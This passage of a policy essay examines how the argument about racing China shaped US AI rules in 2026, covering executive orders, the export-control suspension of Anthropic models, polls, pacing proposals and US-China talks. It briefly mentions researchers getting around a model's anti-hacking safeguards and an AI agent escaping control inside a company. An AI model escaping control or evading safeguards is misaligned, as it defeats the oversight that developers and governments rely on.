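In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The department later intervened in a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

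In a June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House says as a general principle that America "must lead the world in AI without burdening innovators". But it explains the order on state laws by the need to avoid "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime", and complying with 50 different laws would be just as costly if China had no AI industry.

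Some people want federal law to override state AI laws for reasons unrelated to any race. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, argues that developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce and that the resulting national security risks are a federal responsibility. His argument supports replacing state laws with a federal one. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden certain state laws.

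States have continued to regulate AI, and California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 after large technology companies opposed it. Two years later he told state authorities to draw up new proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*.

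### From 90 days to 30

The clearest case of the race argument changing a particular rule came in May 2026. Banks and officials had become alarmed at how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find flaws in software, and the White House drafted an order giving the government early access to such models. Trump postponed the signing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else, and that he didn't want anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

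Industry pressure may also have influenced Trump. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* cites a Semafor report that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for the delay. It adds that the industry's advocates feared that profits would suffer if the order slowed the release of new models.

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared it with the draft in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The revised order added the commerce secretary to the consultations, and it said developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, down from 90. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The National Security Agency (NSA) would still decide which models the order covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.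 Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

The race argument, or the lobbying that went with it, shortened the maximum review by two-thirds but did not eliminate it. The argument was not very strong as a claim about national leads. A company can keep using a model to build its successor while officials examine the current one, so it mainly loses early sales. Those sales do pay for compute, but their connection with China's position is much looser than Trump's remark suggested.

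The White House also defended the new government role by appealing to American leadership. According to its fact sheet, protecting American technology from foreign attackers would help ensure that the country "continues to dominate globally". The order rules out any mandatory licence.

### The government switches off two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* traces the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that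 other available models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter.

Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the government did all of this by unpublished letter, with nothing in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

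OpenAI, like Anthropic, had to accept limits. In late June, under pressure from the administration, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers that the government had vetted. The limits on Anthropic therefore seem unlikely to be just the result of a grudge, although the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March and the two sides were in court. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand China a victory. The government went ahead with them even though the fear of losing to China was now an argument against its own policy.

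Several analysts concluded that the system was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation called it a de facto licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026), two weeks after the shutdown. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but kept it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but wants published thresholds and deadlines so that decisions don't depend on a company's relations with the White House.

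The administration had no AI safety law to use, so export controls were the quickest way to restrain an American company. Congress had granted that power to keep technology away from foreigners and hold rivals back.

### The answers to the September call

Bessent made the most extreme official statement of the race argument four days before Amodei published his essay. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he told a Breitbart event on 8 September, adding that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter. Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. He had held a similar view since at least June, when he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His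 words come closer to a belief in decisive advantage than anything in the Action Plan, because they imply that even America's huge defence budget could not protect the country.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, responded to Amodei the day after the essay appeared. He told CNN that companies could choose to slow down, but "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On NBC the same day, he called for strict regulation to keep AI under control, as long as it did not smother innovation (Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar*, 2026). The moratorium Johnson rejected was a stronger measure than Amodei had proposed.

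Trump used his "who wins AI wins" line with CBS the same day and also said, "We can put guardrails." But on Monday, in posts reproduced in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that his government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and had used it on Amodei. By this account, Trump is willing to restrain AI companies himself but objects to rules that would also bind him.

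Sacks said little about China in the posts quoted by The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He told the companies to slow down if their models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected them of "regulatory capture", meaning they wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors, and thought they also feared being sued. He used the same phrase when Amodei set out his proposed legislation in November, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks has a point about motives, but his advice ignores each company's claim that it can't wait for long unless its rivals wait too.

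At the September hearing, Bessent repeated the charge of regulatory capture and warned Congress not to exempt the laboratories from liability. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* notes that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Such a waiver would protect companies from antitrust law when they coordinate, whereas Bessent described an exemption from paying for damage their models cause. However, OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

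Later that month Johnson called opposition to data centres a "Chinese psyop". Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?* compares this claim with X's report of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, of which roughly 200 had posted about matters that could affect the debate about AI and energy. Foreign interference on that scale can't explain why most Americans polled don't want a data centre nearby.

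On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies' commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight are all voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. After the meeting, Johnson spoke of balancing safety against "the necessity of maintaining our edge over China".

### Talking to China anyway

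Meanwhile, the same officials were negotiating with Beijing. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 16 September that Washington was willing to discuss common dangers. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, then agreed in New York to hold regular talks on AI, shortly before Xi visited Washington.

In early October, Bessent proposed that the U.S. and Chinese governments warn each other about serious AI incidents (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). According to an Arabic summary of the interview by El Balad, an Egyptian news site, he worried about uncontrolled agents and about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He still thought that executives' warnings about human extinction were overblown and that China must not be allowed to overtake the U.S.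 The day before, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) had reported that the president opposed such cooperation.

Two countries racing to develop AI can agree to a warning system more easily than to a limit on the speed of development, because the warning system doesn't require either to give up any progress.

### Rules in Congress, China and Europe

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Responding to talk of easing off, Sanders said, "You hit the brakes," according to Common Dreams. Fear of China did not stop them from proposing a ban, but a bill needs only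 one sponsor to be introduced, and passing this one over a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

De Mooy also describes two less demanding proposals, neither of which would limit the speed of AI development. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

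China regulates AI while competing to develop it. It has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, and it updated its safety governance framework on 14 September 2026, the same day its officials were attacking Amodei's essay. The Straits Times says the update is aimed at threats to China's political system, ideology and infrastructure, not at holding back companies such as DeepSeek. Beijing also seems to prefer rules that do not slow development.

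The European Union has a broad AI law, the AI Act, but has been loosening it. Its AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, simplifies the law and postpones several duties for high-risk systems. Social Europe describes this as part of a years-long push for lighter rules to raise productivity and secure military advantage. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, European governments replied that halting AI was not an option. Competition has delayed parts of the law but has not led to its repeal.

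Strict rules might even help a country compete abroad if they make foreigners trust its AI more. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. The median share who trusted China to regulate AI effectively was 43%, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. But people who liked a country in general also tended to trust its regulation, so the answers may have little to do with the rules themselves.

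### Does the argument prevent rules or select them?

In the United States, the argument that the country must beat China in AI has mostly affected which rules survive. The administration still supports export controls, tests of AI models' hacking ability, criminal prosecution and liability for damage, each of which officials can present as protection against foreigners, criminals or careless companies. Rules that would apply to ordinary AI development, including Biden's oversight policies, state laws and any limit on the pace of development, have done worse.

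In May 2026, Trump would not accept a voluntary preview of up to 90 days because America might lose its lead. Within a month, his administration made the country's most capable public model unavailable to everyone for 19 days. The difference was that officials saw an immediate threat in June and were making the decision themselves, so the length of the delay was probably not what mattered. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* identifies a preference for broad executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking, and Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy".

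So far, though, this selection has prevented any federal limit on the speed of AI development. The argument about China is most relevant to such limits, because a 90-day wait between models might affect who is ahead, while an audit hardly would.

Even so, China may not be the main reason Congress hasn't acted. Johnson blamed the difficulty of finding consensus, and said developers had moved so fast that much of Congress's work from 2024 was obsolete. The Straits Times adds that lawmakers lack technical expertise and can't settle who should regulate AI or how to enforce the rules. These obstacles and the companies' lobbying would remain even without the rivalry with China.

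### What the public thinks

Officials' warnings about China do not match what most voters tell pollsters. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

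In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% answered extremely or very important, and 22% not too important or not at all. More people thought China was ahead (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). Many Americans therefore believe that their country is behind, but they aren't calling for faster development.

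People don't necessarily see a conflict between slowing AI and staying ahead of China. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, just after Amodei's essay, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that respondents preferred slowing AI to stopping it, yet most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. Both would be possible if China also slowed down, or if the United States were far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead.

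Survey questions are more informative when they make people weigh the aims against each other. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that month, described by Attack of the Fanboy, 55% supported slowing AI development, and respondents put safe and responsible development well ahead of global competitiveness. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar ranking from a March poll, but a coalition of artists campaigning for AI rules paid for that poll.

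None of these results shows whether hearing about China changes anyone's mind. An Annenberg poll found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The question didn't mention China, but comparing its results with those of a poll that did would not isolate the effect of mentioning China, because the polls also differ in their dates, samples and other wording. Republicans are less worried about how fast AI is developing and more in favor of competing with China, but party loyalty could explain both.

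A survey experiment would avoid this problem. The pollster would tell a random half of the respondents that a pause might let China take the lead, then ask everyone the same question about a pause. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 4.4 points, small enough to detect a fall in support from 55% to 50% but not one from 55% to 53%.

There is some reason to expect that mentioning China would affect support for regulation. Social Europe describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that presented different scenarios for AI at work. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising profits, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. This happened across the political spectrum, and the scenarios affected opinion more than ideology did. Because the scenarios were about jobs, we can't infer from them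 how large the effect of mentioning China would be.

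## Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

Chinese developers get part of their progress from American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too, though nobody knows by how much. David Sacks gave a common reason for not slowing down when he said, in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". If Chinese developers' pace didn't depend on American models, each month of American delay would take a month off the lead, and nine months would put China in front.

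### What a slowdown would cost

In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of two cases. In one, the government restricts the means of making better models, for example by limiting companies' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. In the other, companies keep building at full speed but test each model for longer before releasing it. The analysis estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American companies so closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, even without an agreement with China.

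Chinese companies distil American models, copy proven methods and buy training data once it is cheaper. A delay to the next American model would delay these benefits too. The leader can even influence what other companies choose to work on. AI Under Heaven cites a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

Recent delays in China support this account. A source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation are partly responsible for the delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects such safeguards to slow updates to existing models first. He thinks losing overseas compute would delay flagships more, since they need large pretraining runs.

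The second reason a slowdown might set a company back less than it seems is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A company that gives up half its chips therefore loses much less than half its progress.

The table shows what the eventual American lead would be, in months, if American companies gave up some of their compute and Chinese companies kept all of theirs. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and uses IFP's figures of 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of compute and 6.5 months recovered through distillation.

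| Compute that American companies keep | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation is still worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation still recovers half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Three-quarters | 11.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

Giving up a quarter of the compute shrinks the lead by less than a quarter under either assumption. For cuts of half or more, the result depends on how much distillation would help the follower. It would probably help less as the gap narrowed, because a follower close behind has less to copy, but nobody has measured this. ChinaTalk predicts that limits on compute would shrink the lead considerably without eliminating it, which fits the table only if the cuts are moderate or distillation does help less as the gap narrows.

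Ordinary safety rules would slow American companies far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the specific rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. By the same arithmetic, giving up 2% of compute would set American companies back about three days.

### Different ways to slow down

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes much deeper cuts. It suggests that companies could be required to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Since reinforcement learning alone takes more than half their compute, this would be at least a tenfold cut. By IFP's figures, the cut would eventually use up almost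 11 of the 13 months.

The group would start aggressive pacing no later than when AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start now. They want the government to loosen the limits if China is about to pull ahead.

Another of the group's options would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow companies most if automation made progress very fast, so someone who doubts that it will should expect the rule to slow them only a little. But ChinaTalk puts the true American lead, counting unreleased models, at about nine months. Chinese developers using their newest models would therefore have automated AI researchers about as good as the Americans', though they could run fewer of them.

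IFP prefers a conditional rule. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research were likely to be dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move compute and staff from that research into new applications or safety work. ChinaTalk also credits Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought with working out how the United States might pace AI. Pacing AI is different from pausing it, which Leicht (2026) calls "bad policy and worse politics" in the subtitle of *Press Play To Continue*.

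ChinaTalk's second case, longer testing before release, would protect the lead better. Suppose Chinese developers save six months by following American companies, and the Americans delay their releases by six months. The Chinese developers would go about six months without new American models to learn from, so the true gap would stay about the same and might even grow. Customers could think the gap had shrunk, because a Chinese company might release a model while a better American one, finished months earlier, was still unreleased. American companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

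But delaying a release does not slow the growth of capabilities. A company could use the unreleased model to build the next one, and the model could still escape control inside the company. The nine-month rule deals with this danger, but it would probably put new models on sale before their developers could use them for research, which would give followers more to copy.

### Why China might keep going

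Chinese developers might respond by doing more original research. They already lead in some work on efficiency. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, while the company's flagship model was late. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and the company says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large.

ChinaTalk replies that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, and that Chinese ideas also reach American companies. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to find better methods faster. This argument is persuasive about the present, but Chinese companies might behave differently if they had nothing left to copy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating instead of doing original work. A long American slowdown could persuade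 more Chinese executives to agree with him.

Followers could also keep learning from models already on sale. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. But a coding agent often edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, where anyone can record what it does. Chinese companies can check the code themselves and train on those records to improve at coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

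More chips would also help China catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the best Western chip had about ten times the computing power of the best Chinese one in 2018 and about three times as much when the article was written. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

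The Chinese government could also pool its companies' compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, and warned that China could catch up by concentrating its chips in one project. By IFP's figures, a project with four times the compute of today's leading Chinese AI companies would gain 6.5 months.

Theft could erase American companies' lead, however fast they worked. The AI Futures Project thinks these companies are far from being able to keep out another state's spies, so racing to superhuman AI might give China the same capabilities almost immediately. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, they could end up with a larger lead at the stage where it mattered most. But keeping a model on a company's servers for an extra six months also gives spies more time to steal it.

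Even if none of this happened, a complete US halt would eventually let China catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year. That is longer than the current gap of four to eight months because Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from. The group thinks the United States could use most of that year for safety and then speed up again. The plan depends on American officials noticing in time that China was close.

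China has its own reasons to keep developing AI. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that China is closing the gap with the United States in models and adding electricity generation much faster, so a limit now would constrain it just as its advantages were starting to matter. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) says China has been building its own international AI organisation rather than waiting to be invited to join a Western slowdown.

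### How far ahead is far enough?

Amodei's plan limits any slowdown among democracies to the size of their lead over China, so a slowdown depends on how large a lead officials would accept as safe. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans judge the gap by China's chips, energy and ambitions as well as its models, and often mistake its plans for achievements. Each new worry makes the existing lead seem too small to allow a slowdown.

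Trump's remarks in September support her. He told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That lead is much longer than most estimates, and on Amodei's reasoning it would leave plenty of time for caution, but Trump gave it as a reason not to slow down.

### What an agreement would have to verify

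The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year of extra time by slowing down alone, but that an international agreement could provide years and possibly decades. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, its recommended scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls joint regulation with China the plan's "linchpin". Each country would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, how its data centres were using them, and how capable its models were.

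The largest data centres are the easiest to find. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan describes American sites that use about a gigawatt of power and hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Small sites are much harder to spot, and smuggling makes chips difficult to count. The AI Futures Project calls the chips outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to limit them before any agreement begins.

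It is harder still to tell what a data centre is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Answering questions requires much less traffic between distant chips, so inspectors could attach monitoring devices called network taps to the cables and look for the difference. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. A company could also pay an outside customer to generate training data and send it back.

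The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with the same access as employees would be enough for American companies, if the law also protected whistleblowers and punished cheating severely. Rival governments could tamper with equipment or hide whole sites, so an agreement between them would need stronger monitoring hardware that is not yet ready. Without it, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because inspectors can more easily confirm that a chip is off than what it is computing. The two countries would also have to agree on the auditors and let them see valuable secrets.

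A country could gain a huge advantage by cheating on a five-year agreement to slow down. Moderate cuts in compute slow progress only a little, and for the same reason a small secret project could be effective. By IFP's figures, a project with a sixteenth of a country's compute would be only about 13 months behind a full-scale one. This estimate assumes that the secret project could keep adding chips as fast as an open one, so monitoring chip factories, which are few and hard to hide, might limit cheating more than searching for every existing chip.

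A long agreement would bring another danger. Both countries might accumulate chips that they weren't using to improve AI, and if the agreement collapsed, they could start using them all for that purpose at once. Progress might then be faster than if they had never stopped.

### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. Under the plan Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would control uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants, and inspect every country. It could punish violators, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would surrender its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto.

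The American timetable would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge of how to build them. Soviet scientists started their first reactor that December, and the Security Council never approved the plan.

Agreement was easier in 1963, when both countries had large arsenals and neither had to accept the other's monopoly. The Limited Test Ban Treaty outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Negotiators had spent years trying to ban all tests, but instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, since each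 country could detect the banned tests from outside the other's borders, for instance by collecting radioactive dust with aircraft. Neither country had much to gain from cheating, because both could legally test underground. They did so for decades, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

An informal halt to testing had already failed. The two countries stopped in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests prepared in secret. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but not atmospheric tests until the following April. With thousands of nuclear weapons, it could tolerate a delay of almost eight months. A delay that long in AI would exceed most estimates of the American lead, which is a serious problem for any plan to slow down alone and speed up again if China gets close.

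An agreement to limit AI would need intrusive inspections like those that helped defeat the Baruch Plan for nuclear control in 1946. But the United States and China are more evenly matched than the United States and the Soviet Union were then, since China already builds models only months behind the best. An agreement could start, as the nuclear test ban did, with things each side can see for itself, such as very large new data centres. Developers might then move their work to smaller sites, much as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

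### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold further talks by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's summary, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

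Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow down. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's more measured call to keep AI "always under human control". Afterwards, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leading country does not open up its technology to its rival. That attitude would make inspections very hard to negotiate.

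On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that a new AI dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Five days later, the Commerce Department issued its new restrictions on Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's summary of the meeting said the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

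The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this had nothing to do with competition. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without a text, it is unclear what counts as a major operation or as human involvement, and neither country can check how the other's commanders use AI.

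Trump's position on civilian AI is also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. But in a speech in Shenzhen the same week, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

An incident channel can be useful even without limits on AI. A warning that an AI agent has escaped would help the other government protect its computers, and might stop it from mistaking the agent's actions for an attack. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. But the hotline did not require either side to reveal how many missiles it had, and the AI channel likewise does not require either to reveal its chips or training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
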